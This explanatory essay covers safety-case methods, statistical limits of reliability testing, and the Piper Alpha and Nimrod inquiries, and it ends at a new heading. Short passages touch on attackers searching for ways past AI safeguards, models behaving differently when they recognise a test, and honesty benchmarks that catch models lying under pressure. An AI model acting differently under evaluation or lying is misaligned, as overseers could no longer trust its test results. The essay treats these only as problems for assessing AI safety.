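A safety case starts with hazards, which are states of a system that could lead to harm. Engineers have several techniques for finding them, but *Safety Case Development*, an early paper by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid from the University of York, argues that none is powerful enough alone. A fault tree, for example, works back from a bad outcome to the failures that could cause it, while a failure modes and effects analysis works forward from a failed component to the consequences.

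The usual order of work is:

1. Identify the hazards and record them in a hazard log.
2. Assess the risk of each one, meaning how likely it is and how much harm it could do.
3. Set safety requirements that remove the hazard or make the risk acceptable.
4. Design and build the system to meet those requirements.
5. Claim that the system is safe enough, explain why, and point to the evidence.

Wilson and colleagues found that companies often treated the last step as a matter of presentation and left it until after construction. By then, only a few key people remembered the reasons for many design decisions. When the York researchers studied real safety cases, they always had to annotate and cross-reference the documents to find the argument, though it was often convincing.

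Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a valid safety case at every stage of a plant's life. *Safety cases*, ONR's guide for inspectors, describes the early version as mostly a statement of intentions and principles. Before construction, the company shows that the detailed design meets its safety objectives, and before operation it shows that the plant as built meets them too. It then updates the case after modifications, failures and new findings, reviews the whole case about every ten years, and prepares new versions for shutdown and decommissioning.

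### Two ways to draw an argument

Most structured safety cases use one of two notations. In the Claims, Arguments, Evidence notation, a claim is a statement that is either true or false, and evidence is something people have observed, measured or calculated. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports a larger claim. In Goal Structuring Notation, which the York group developed, claims are called goals, arguments are called strategies and pieces of evidence are called solutions. This notation also has symbols for assumptions and for the reasons behind a strategy.

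Either way, the result is a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. An assessor who distrusts one test report can follow the lines upward and see which claims depend on it.

ONR tells inspectors not to insist on any notation, and to focus on whether logical argument and evidence demonstrate safety. Its guide repeats a warning from Tim Kelly, one of the York researchers, that complex coloured diagrams can give their makers and readers too much confidence.

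### A small example

An invented company wants to sell an infusion pump, a machine that delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a rate set by a nurse. The top claim in its safety case is that, on a hospital ward, the pump is acceptably unlikely to give a patient a dangerous overdose. Two sub-claims support it:

- **The pump does not deliver the drug faster than the set rate.** The evidence is a bench test in which 200 pumps ran for a month and none exceeded the set rate by more than 5 per cent.
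- **Nurses do not set a dangerous rate.** The pump displays a warning if the rate is above the drug's limit. In a trial, 40 nurses saw the warning and all of them corrected the rate.

The assessor raises three defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in a safety case.

| Defeater | What it puts in doubt | Company's response | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
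| The bench test used an earlier version of the pump's software | The evidence about the delivery rate | It repeats the test with the current version, and the pumps pass | Answered |
| If someone takes the tube out of the pump, the drug can run into the patient by gravity | The step from the two sub-claims to the top claim | It adds a valve that closes the tube, tests the valve and adds a third sub-claim | Answered by changing the pump |
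| The nurses in the trial were rested and knew that researchers were watching | The evidence about nurses | It has no results from ordinary night shifts | Open |

The assessor found the gravity problem by asking whether the two sub-claims covered every way an overdose could happen. More bench tests or nurse trials would not have revealed it, because the patient could get an overdose even if both sub-claims were true.

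The company can deal with the open defeater by running a trial on night shifts, which takes time. It can redesign the pump so that nobody can override the limit. Or it can narrow the top claim to wards where a second nurse checks every rate, and start selling to those wards sooner. If it thinks the remaining doubt is too small to matter, it can explain why, and the assessor can disagree.

### Assurance 2.0

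Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI, have proposed stricter rules for building and judging such arguments. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they acknowledge that many people think assurance slows innovation. They expect more rigour to make assurance faster, because developers would know what each step requires and would stop adding evidence "just in case".

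Assurance 2.0 requires every step to include a written reason why the smaller claims, taken together, guarantee the larger one. In many safety cases they only strongly suggest it. The missing piece is often an unstated assumption that the list of hazards or components is complete. Assurance 2.0 makes this assumption an explicit side-claim that needs its own support. For the pump, the side-claim would be that an overdose can happen only if the pump delivers too fast or the nurse sets too high a rate. Having to defend that claim would have given the company a better chance of finding the gravity problem before the assessor did.

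Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to search for defeaters, or reasons to doubt a claim, as systematically as engineers search for hazards. Some defeaters show that the evidence is too weak for the claim, such as the fact that a test was run on old software. Others contradict the claim, such as a report that a pump delivered twice the set rate. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats a claim as unsupported until every doubt raised about it is resolved. The developer can show that the doubt is mistaken, change the system or the argument, or openly accept a minor remaining doubt. Answered defeaters stay on record so that later reviewers can see how the developer dealt with them.

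A developer can also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. For the pump, someone would use the best evidence they could find to try to prove that it does give dangerous overdoses. This is meant to counteract confirmation bias, the habit of reading evidence as support for what one already believes. People who write safety cases are especially prone to it because their job is to argue that the system is safe.

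### Weighing the evidence

A test result can agree with a claim and still be poor evidence for it. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure they use, from codebreaking in the Second World War, is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

log [*P*(evidence | claim true) / *P*(evidence | claim false)].

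Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that nurses on real wards reliably respond to the pump's warning. A trial with rested nurses would succeed 90 per cent of the time if they do, but might still succeed 60 per cent of the time if they don't, because people behave better under observation. The ratio of these two probabilities is 1.5, so a successful trial raises the assessor's confidence only to 60 per cent. A trial on ordinary night shifts might succeed 90 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 10 per cent if it is false. That ratio is 9, so success raises confidence to 90 per cent.

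Repeating the trial with other rested nurses would add little, because everyone would already expect it to succeed. A different kind of evidence usually adds more. Bloomfield and Rushby think that rough judgements such as "low" or "high" are enough to expose weak evidence, and do not generally expect assessors to calculate exact values at this stage.

They also separate what a test measured from what the developer wants to conclude. Their example is a wartime study of American aircraft that had returned from combat, with 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselages and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the engines had fewer holes because aircraft with heavy engine damage had crashed, and he advised putting armour where the returning aircraft had few holes. The counts were accurate, but they covered only damage that aircraft had survived, so the higher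 count for the fuselage did not show that it needed armour most.

### When to stop looking for doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby say that developers and assessors can stop working on a safety case when they are confident that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. They call such a case indefeasible. It may still contain small doubts if people have knowingly accepted them.

This standard is demanding, but it still depends on human judgement. A team that has overlooked a hazard may feel as confident as one that has found them all. The method also leaves open how strong the evidence must be. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which tries the method on a safety case for an AI model, notes that practitioners have to choose their own thresholds. A developer in a hurry could choose low ones. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the explicit use of defeaters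 is new and that the best ways to find and manage them need further evaluation.

### What a nuclear inspector looks for

ONR published its current guide in June 2026 to replace two older ones. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) explains that the change followed a government review that recommended simpler safety cases. ONR hopes companies will write documents their staff actually use, and that Britain will get new nuclear plants sooner without lowering safety standards.

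The company that runs the site owns the safety case and is legally responsible for it. Inspectors review the company's work in as much depth as the hazard justifies, but they don't redo it. The table gives some of the questions an inspector has to answer, with signs of trouble that ONR lists from past experience.

| Question | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Does the case match the real plant? | The writers know little about the plant, or have not considered the combined effect of many modifications |
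| Does it cover all hazards and ways of operating, including shutdown and maintenance? | It treats human error superficially or ignores faults that occur together |
| Can a reader follow each claim to its evidence? | Expert opinion takes the place of evidence, without enough challenge |
| Has the company reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable? | It wrote the justification after it had already made its decisions |
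| Does the plant have sound protection, such as several layers of defence? | The company uses probabilities to make up for weak engineering |

ONR also wants the company to point out weaknesses and uncertainties in its own case. If the company used AI to draft the text or analyse safety, it should disclose this and check the results properly. The guide includes an appendix on the poor safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, so that inspectors can recognise the same faults elsewhere.

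Inspectors have few fixed rules to apply. As ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide* explains, most conditions of a nuclear licence set a goal and let the company decide how to meet it. The broader principles that inspectors use, in ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, are mostly guidance. ONR consulted on a revision of them until 18 September and expected to publish the final version in December, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026). This flexibility lets a company propose a new kind of design without waiting for new rules, but it also makes the result depend heavily on the inspector's skill.

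### What the regulator can refuse

ONR can set hold points between stages of a project, such as design, construction and operation. It expects an adequate safety case before the company goes on to the next stage, because some mistakes, such as a layout that prevents safe operation, are very hard to correct once builders have poured the concrete. A company that fails to persuade ONR has to improve the case or the design before it can continue.

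Refusal is more complicated once a plant is running. ONR can order a company to review its safety case, and can take enforcement action if ONR finds a significant shortcoming or the company responds inadequately. If a review uncovers a major danger, ONR expects the company to act immediately rather than wait for the review to finish. If the company can justify running the plant for only part of the next ten years, it must show that operation is safe for the time being and plan to shut down by a set date.

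An inspector's objection therefore carries more weight than an objection from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose advice the company's leadership can reject.

### NASA's study of confidence scores

An assessor who accepts an argument may still want to know how much confidence it deserves. A single figure would be convenient for a manager deciding on a release. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) of NASA's Langley Research Center examined 12 methods of calculating such a figure.

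Five of the methods used Bayesian networks, in which the probability of each claim depends on the probabilities of the claims or evidence beneath it. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related approach, which scores support, opposition and uncertainty separately. One used a weighted average. In every method, people rate the evidence and a formula combines their ratings, step by step, into a score for the top claim.

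Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then changed some details to see whether the scores still made sense. They found implausible results for nine methods. Two others had no example they could reproduce, and the last one's example was unsuitable for this kind of test. The table shows three of the results.

| Change to the example | Type of method | Score before | Score after |
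|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence about one of 21 hazards becomes almost worthless | Dempster–Shafer | 80% | 77% |
| With that bad evidence still in place, 19 of the other hazards count as one | Dempster–Shafer | 77% | 8% |
| Confidence that the list of hazards is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.1% | Bayesian network | 90% | 86% |

In the first example, the method rated the argument acceptable because there was good evidence about 20 of the hazards, even though there wasn't for the other one. In the next, counting the hazards differently made an acceptable argument unacceptable, although the system and the evidence stayed the same. The last result would leave someone 86 per cent confident that a system was safe while almost certain that its hazard list was incomplete.

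Another method could give very high confidence in a hazard log written by one incompetent engineer and checked by another, because its criteria covered whether information about their competence existed but not whether they were competent. Yet another could not distinguish between two systems when one was at least 100,000 times as risky as the other. It measured the frequency and severity of failures separately, so it did not show whether the frequent failures were the severe ones.

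Only two of the methods came with a test. In one, 31 students rated arguments, and the method's scores differed from their ratings by roughly as much as the students' own ratings changed when they rated the same argument again. But the inventors had used the same students' answers to set up the method. The other test surveyed 21 safety experts instead of measuring accuracy, and 13 agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate.

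Graydon and Holloway concluded that, without strong and direct evidence that the scores are trustworthy, nobody could justify relying on these methods to decide which critical systems to deploy. They worried that decision-makers may trust a number more than an equally uncertain opinion in words, because the number looks precise. A bad score could therefore create false confidence and hasten a release. Graydon and Holloway did not claim that the underlying theories of probability were wrong.

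Their examples show that the methods can fail, but not how often they would fail in practice. They suggested checking whether different people get similar scores for the same argument, whether different sound arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with high scores have fewer accidents. The last check would be difficult, because serious accidents are rare and companies usually keep their safety cases confidential.

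### The defenders' reply

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, think that most of these methods failed because they used the same calculation to establish both whether an argument made sense and how strong it was. In Assurance 2.0, people first resolve the defeaters and check the logic, then calculate a score only if the argument passes.

This would prevent the most absurd results. An assessor would reject a safety case before calculating anything if the evidence about a hazard was almost worthless or the hazard list was almost certainly incomplete. For less extreme doubts about the list, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the assessor's confidence that the company has eliminated the listed hazards by the assessor's confidence that the list is complete. If these are 90 and 85 per cent, confidence in the top claim is 76.5 per cent.

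They also gave up their earlier formulas for general use. One of these multiplied the confidence in all the sub-claims, so 20 sub-claims at 99 per cent each would give only 82 per cent. Removing part of the argument could raise the score. In the new method, the formula depends on why the developer divided the claim. If the sub-claims cover separate parts of a problem, the assessor can take an average. If they are different ways of checking the same thing, such as testing software and analysing its code, together they can justify more confidence than either alone.

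Bloomfield and Rushby's answer about counting hazards is weaker. Averaging one sub-claim at 95 per cent and another at 50 per cent gives 72.5 per cent. Splitting the stronger one into ten smaller sub-claims, each at 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9 per cent. They call this example contrived, because a claim usually divides naturally and ten small test campaigns would each deserve less confidence than one large one. That may be true of honest assessors, but a developer who wanted a higher score could choose the divisions that produced it.

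An average can also hide a moderate weakness that passes the check for logic. If 19 sub-claims have 99 per cent confidence and one has 80 per cent, the average is 98 per cent, even if the weak one concerns the deadliest hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors should look at the figures throughout the argument, where the 80 per cent would stand out. This is good advice, but a manager who sees only the final score will still miss the weak sub-claim.

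The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Bloomfield and Rushby do not want a score to replace the search for defeaters or the logic check. They recommend it mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence is worth gathering. However, they answer Graydon and Holloway's examples by explaining why the new method would avoid those problems. Showing that assessors who use the method reach better decisions would take experiments or accident records.

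Bloomfield and Rushby also use confidence to correct a developer's estimate of risk. If *c* is the chance that the safety argument is right, then

overall risk = *c* × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − *c*) × (risk if it is wrong).

Suppose an AI company argues that the yearly risk of a disaster is one in ten million, the limit that Buhl and colleagues used in their sketch of an AI safety case. Suppose also that the risk would be one in a thousand if the argument were wrong. An assessor who is 99 per cent confident in the argument should then put the overall risk at about one in 100,000, which is 100 times the limit. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1 per cent chance that the argument is wrong, so the company would gain little by making its own estimate more precise.

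## What tests and operating records can prove

A company can rely less on its safety argument if it runs the system many times and counts the failures. This works well for fairly common failures, but measuring very rare ones takes an impractical number of trials.

### What a record without failures means

Let *p* be the chance that a system fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, so that the result of one tells nothing about the next, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A system with a high failure rate would rarely produce a clean record. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

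(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 95 per cent means that a tester who always uses this rule will set the bound too low at most 5 per cent of the time. The chance that this particular system is below the bound may not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on what else the tester knows about the system.

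The table applies the rule to an imaginary AI assistant that handles 100 million requests a day.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 300 |
| 300,000,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 |

The true number may be much lower, or zero. Whether 300 failures a day would be acceptable depends on whether a failure is a rude reply or working instructions for a weapon. A single failure during testing raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

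Some safety targets are far too strict to prove from an operating record alone. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of an AI safety case allows at most a one in ten million chance of a disaster each year. A company would need 30 million years without a disaster to prove from its record that it meets this target.

### Why testing cannot establish the reliability of flight software

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone cannot establish the failure rates that aviation requires of its most critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or one in ten billion hours. At that rate, ten copies of the system running day and night would take about 114,000 years on average to produce one failure. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating the rate through failure-free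 operation would take three times as long.

Engineers have tried to avoid this problem by repairing each fault they find and extrapolating from the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied that method to an experimental program whose failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. On that trend, the program would meet the aviation limit after 23 repairs. But each remaining fault appears less often than the one before, so finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

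Another approach is to have separate teams write the same program and use the answer that most versions give. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, at least two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers make similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than independence would predict. A century of testing could also easily miss shared failures, even if they happened a thousand times as often as independence implies. AI developers face a similar problem when they add a filter to a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, because one trick may get past both.

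Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered these methods along with less formal arguments from good engineering practice. They found that combining different kinds of evidence can justify a stronger claim, but not a claim of ultrahigh dependability.

AI developers have one advantage over aircraft makers. They can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so a million test conversations need not take long. Butler and Finelli accept that very fast testing can work for a system that receives inputs only rarely in normal use. But they point out that someone must also decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. If the judge of an AI model's answers, whether a person or another model, catches only half the failures, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*. If the judge never recognises some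 kind of failure, the tests provide no bound for that kind.

### How far a self-driving car must drive

In 2016 the research institute RAND published a similar calculation for self-driving cars in Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*. The calculation started from the 2013 American rates of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
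|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if the cars have a clean record | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first figure for deaths again comes from the 3/*n* rule, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. The last row assumes the company wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement.

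Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At RAND's rate for human drivers, about three people would have died over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would barely show that Waymo's cars were as safe. RAND's rate is also a rough benchmark, because it covers motorcycles and all types of road, while Waymo's comparisons leave out freeways. Waymo does not report deaths separately and acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

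The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about 183 crashes with injuries, while human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance in the same areas. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, the figures are about 3 and 58. These differences are large enough to be statistically significant, and a large improvement takes fewer miles to detect than the 20 per cent improvement in RAND's example.

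An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supports the result. It examined about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that the study counted only crashes serious enough that people would normally report them to the police. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. In Austin the overall crash rate was 4 per cent higher than for human drivers, although the sample there was small. The institute classified the crashes itself but relied on Waymo for the number of driverless miles.

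Waymo gathered this evidence by carrying passengers, so the evidence could not have justified the first release. The company says it relies on a safety case before releasing new software, then checks the result against the road record. Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain at release, and recommended pilot projects and rules that change as evidence arrives. As with twin-engine airliners, a good record can justify wider use, provided early use is limited enough for society to tolerate the failures it reveals.

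### Adding what engineers know about the design

An assessor usually knows something about a system before the tests begin, such as that its makers followed a careful process or mathematically checked part of the software. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with test results, but it needs a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few assessors can justify a prior in that much detail, and one chosen for convenience may make the system look safer than the evidence warrants.

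In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor needs to state only what the evidence supports, for example that they are 90 per cent confident that the system fails at most once in a million uses. Many priors fit that statement. The method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the tests, as *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains.

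Suppose the company wants to claim a failure rate of no more than one in a thousand. The worst prior puts 90 per cent of the probability at exactly one in a million. It puts the other 10 per cent just above one in a thousand, where the claim is false but the system has the best chance of passing the tests anyway. After *n* independent tests without a failure, confidence in the claim is at least

0.9*a* / (0.9*a* + 0.1*b*),

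where *a* = (1 − 0.000001)^*n* and *b* = (1 − 0.001)^*n* are the chances that the good and bad systems would pass every test.

After 1,000 tests, confidence in the claim is 96 per cent. Someone who used only the 3/*n* rule would need about 3,000 tests to support the same claim with 95 per cent confidence. The evidence about the design has therefore reduced the testing needed by about two-thirds, although the two kinds of confidence do not mean quite the same thing. But the assessor's confidence that the system fails at most once in a million uses stays at 90 per cent, because in the worst case the true failure rate is only slightly above that limit and 1,000 tests could not reveal the difference.

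*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the more of the prior an assessor can justify, the closer the result gets to that of ordinary Bayesian inference. The assessor still needs a basis for the prior. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgement to remain important, because people can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true. Experts have less to base that judgement on when they assess an AI model, because training produces billions of numbers instead of a written design, which leaves little to inspect before the tests begin.

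*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a clean record can even reduce confidence in a system when the prior evidence is weak and the tests may not be independent. In a made-up case, an assessor is 90 per cent confident that a system fails once in 1,000 uses and that its tests are independent. The remaining 10 per cent is for the possibility that the system fails once in 100 uses, but the tests are so alike that it will pass all of them or none. The better system would pass all of 1,000 tests only 37 per cent of the time, and the worse one 99 per cent of the time. After 1,000 passes, the assessor's confidence in the better system should therefore fall from 90 to 77 per cent. More passes on the same kind of test would reduce it further, so the company needs different tests.

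### Why AI models break the rules

The 3/*n* rule applies only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose 1 per cent of the requests to the imaginary assistant are in a language that the tests left out, and it fails on a tenth of those. It would then fail 100,000 times a day on those requests alone, however many tests it had passed. Small differences in wording can also matter, as they did in the AI Security Institute's simulation with Astra. A failure rate measured under one set of instructions may not hold for customers who write different ones.

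AI developers also change their products often. Strictly, the count of failure-free trials restarts with each new version, unless the company can show that the change could not affect safety. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions because each version alone has too few for most comparisons. The combined record measures its cars' average effect on road safety, but a new version could be worse than the average. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* describes an update that may not have worked. Waymo updated its whole fleet by November 2025 because some of its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The American road-safety regulator later opened an investigation after finding that most of the reported incidents had happened since the update. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that Waymo's recall filing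 reported no collisions, so crash statistics would not have revealed the fault.

Attackers search for failures instead of meeting them by chance, so a failure rate measured on ordinary requests is weak evidence of how well a safeguard resists attack. If one varied attempt in a million gets past a safeguard, someone who makes three million attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of finding a way through, which they can then reuse and share. Testers can get better evidence by searching for failures themselves and recording how much skill, time and computing power they used, but a more determined attacker may still find a failure they missed.

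A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, which limited what Apollo Research could conclude about Astra in 2026.

### Safety benchmarks that measured general ability

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks used to compare models. In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues reported in *Safetywashing* that scores on many safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with models' general capability. A test of whether a model's answers are true, for example, partly measures how much the model knows. A company could therefore present a general improvement in its model as progress on safety.

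Researchers have since built tests that try to separate the two. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) first establishes what a model believes, then checks whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Other tests, including those of Astra, count misconduct directly. These scores are better evidence about safety, but the 3/*n* rule still applies. A model that told no lies in 1,000 test conversations could still lie in up to 0.3 per cent of similar ones.

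## What accident inquiries found about safety cases

Disasters are too rare for operating records to show whether safety cases prevent them, so much of the evidence comes from inquiries into single accidents. One inquiry led Britain to require safety cases on offshore oil platforms. Another examined the loss of an aircraft after officials had rated the fatal hazard as tolerable in its safety case.

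### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and the fires that followed destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil production platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen led a two-year public inquiry. According to *Process Safety*, an article from the Society of Petroleum Engineers, he found catastrophic failures in how managers controlled risk on the platform, and shortcomings in the regulations.

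Until then, inspectors had enforced one set of rigid rules on every installation, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991). Such rules cover only the dangers their writers thought of. Cullen made 106 recommendations, and Hansard (1990), the record of debates in Parliament, shows that the government accepted the main one. Each operator would carry out a formal and comprehensive safety assessment of its own installation, and the regulator would keep reviewing it.

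The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, guidance from Britain's military aircraft regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, quotes Cullen's reasons. He thought the people a failure would directly affect should organise safety. He saw a safety case as a way for the operator to show itself that its activities were safe, and as part of a continuing dialogue with the regulator.

The new regulations took effect in 1993. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, explains in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) that, after November 1995, nobody could legally operate an offshore installation in British waters unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

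### The fire hazard on the Nimrod

The Nimrod was a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to examine the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009.

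The hazard had built up over two decades. In about 1969 the manufacturer fitted a duct that carried hot air between engines, so that the crew could shut an engine down in flight and restart it. *Risk management*, in the Journal of Petroleum Technology, describes how the duct ran close to fuel pipes, through the bottom of a bay where fuel could pool. In about 1979 the manufacturer added another system that used hot air, and in about 1989 it installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment, which could make a tank overflow. Some of the pipework reached 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no automatic fire suppression.

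Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling, and that a leaking coupling was the next most likely source. He had no doubt that the hot ducting had ignited the fuel.

### How the safety case missed the danger

New rules in 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. The Nimrod's safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team the third. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

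The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes what each of them did:

1. BAE Systems rushed the work. It left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. The fire hazard from the hot ducting, number H73, was one of these.
2. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open.
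3. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting. It then approved the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports.
4. The project team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. It also approved the work, then rated the remaining hazards itself and classed H73 as "tolerable".

The project team's leader, George Baber, told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable". According to Army Technology, he thought it should have had a higher grade, which would have required further action.

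Haddon-Cave added in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped write the safety case and very few people there knew it existed. The Ministry had therefore left out the crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft every day.

Haddon-Cave also blamed the Ministry's senior leadership. In 1998 a review team warned that the Nimrod force had too few people and too many demands on it, but officials dismissed this as crew-room talk. The Ministry's logistics organisation then set out to cut its costs by 20 per cent. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, concludes that these cuts and constant reorganisation distracted Baber and a colleague from the safety case but did not excuse them.

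### Where false confidence entered

The people involved in the Nimrod safety case were falsely confident before the analysis began. Haddon-Cave found that they widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. But 30 years of successful flying doesn't rule out a risk of fire that destroys one aircraft in several decades. The later flights also differed from the earlier ones because the aircraft were older, used more heavily and refuelled in the air.

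After the handover in 2004, officials at the Ministry and QinetiQ mistook the assumption for a finding. They believed that specialists had checked the aircraft, although they would have learned otherwise from BAE Systems' own reports. Once H73 was classed as tolerable, nobody had a reason to act on it. In November 2004, while the safety case was unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. This was a defeater for any claim that the ducting was safe, and Haddon-Cave thought it should have been a "wake up call".

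The Nimrod's flights did not depend on the safety case, so it did not bring deployment forward. Because the safety case failed, the Ministry of Defence missed a chance to stop or change the flights. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. Baber told the inquest that the Nimrod would not have been passed as safe to fly if his team had known what it knew later, according to a BBC report copied in the aviation forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*. The RAF also had a less drastic option than grounding the fleet, which was to stop refuelling Nimrods in the air. It did this after the accident, as the Ministry noted in its response to the review.

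The RAF would probably have kept flying the Nimrod without a safety case, as it had for three decades. It needed the aircraft in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the replacement was late. The Nimrod is therefore good evidence that a poor safety case can fail to stop a dangerous operation, but weaker evidence that it can cause one. Haddon-Cave made the stronger claim in his speech, saying that safety cases had become positively dangerous because they gave people a false sense of security. Showing this for the Nimrod would require finding a check or repair that somebody would have carried out if there had been no safety case.

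### Haddon-Cave's remedies

Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", so that writers would not start by assuming the aircraft was safe. Each type of aircraft would have one short document that was easy to find and understand and focused mainly on the worst hazards. The services and their regulator would write it instead of paying a contractor, and the people who flew and maintained the aircraft would have a major role. He also recommended an independent authority for military airworthiness.

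Many of the faults were already known. Lord Cullen had led another inquiry, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, and reported in 2001. Witnesses told him that railway companies relied on consultants to write their safety cases and that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened in practice. One witness, a former railway inspector, said that auditors seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

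The remedies were also hard to put into practice. According to its manual, the Military Aviation Authority found in audits that people still had a poor understanding of how to develop and use a robust safety case. Too often, the safety case was a collection of evidence with nothing connecting it to a claim about safety. The authority commissioned research on the problem, with findings reported in 2016, and rewrote its rules.

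Haddon-Cave recommended that the regulator own the risk case, but a regulator that helps to write an argument is less likely to look for flaws in it. Under the authority's manual, the people accountable for operating the aircraft must demonstrate that it is safe, which is closer to what Cullen proposed.

### Leveson's criticism and Wilkinson's reply

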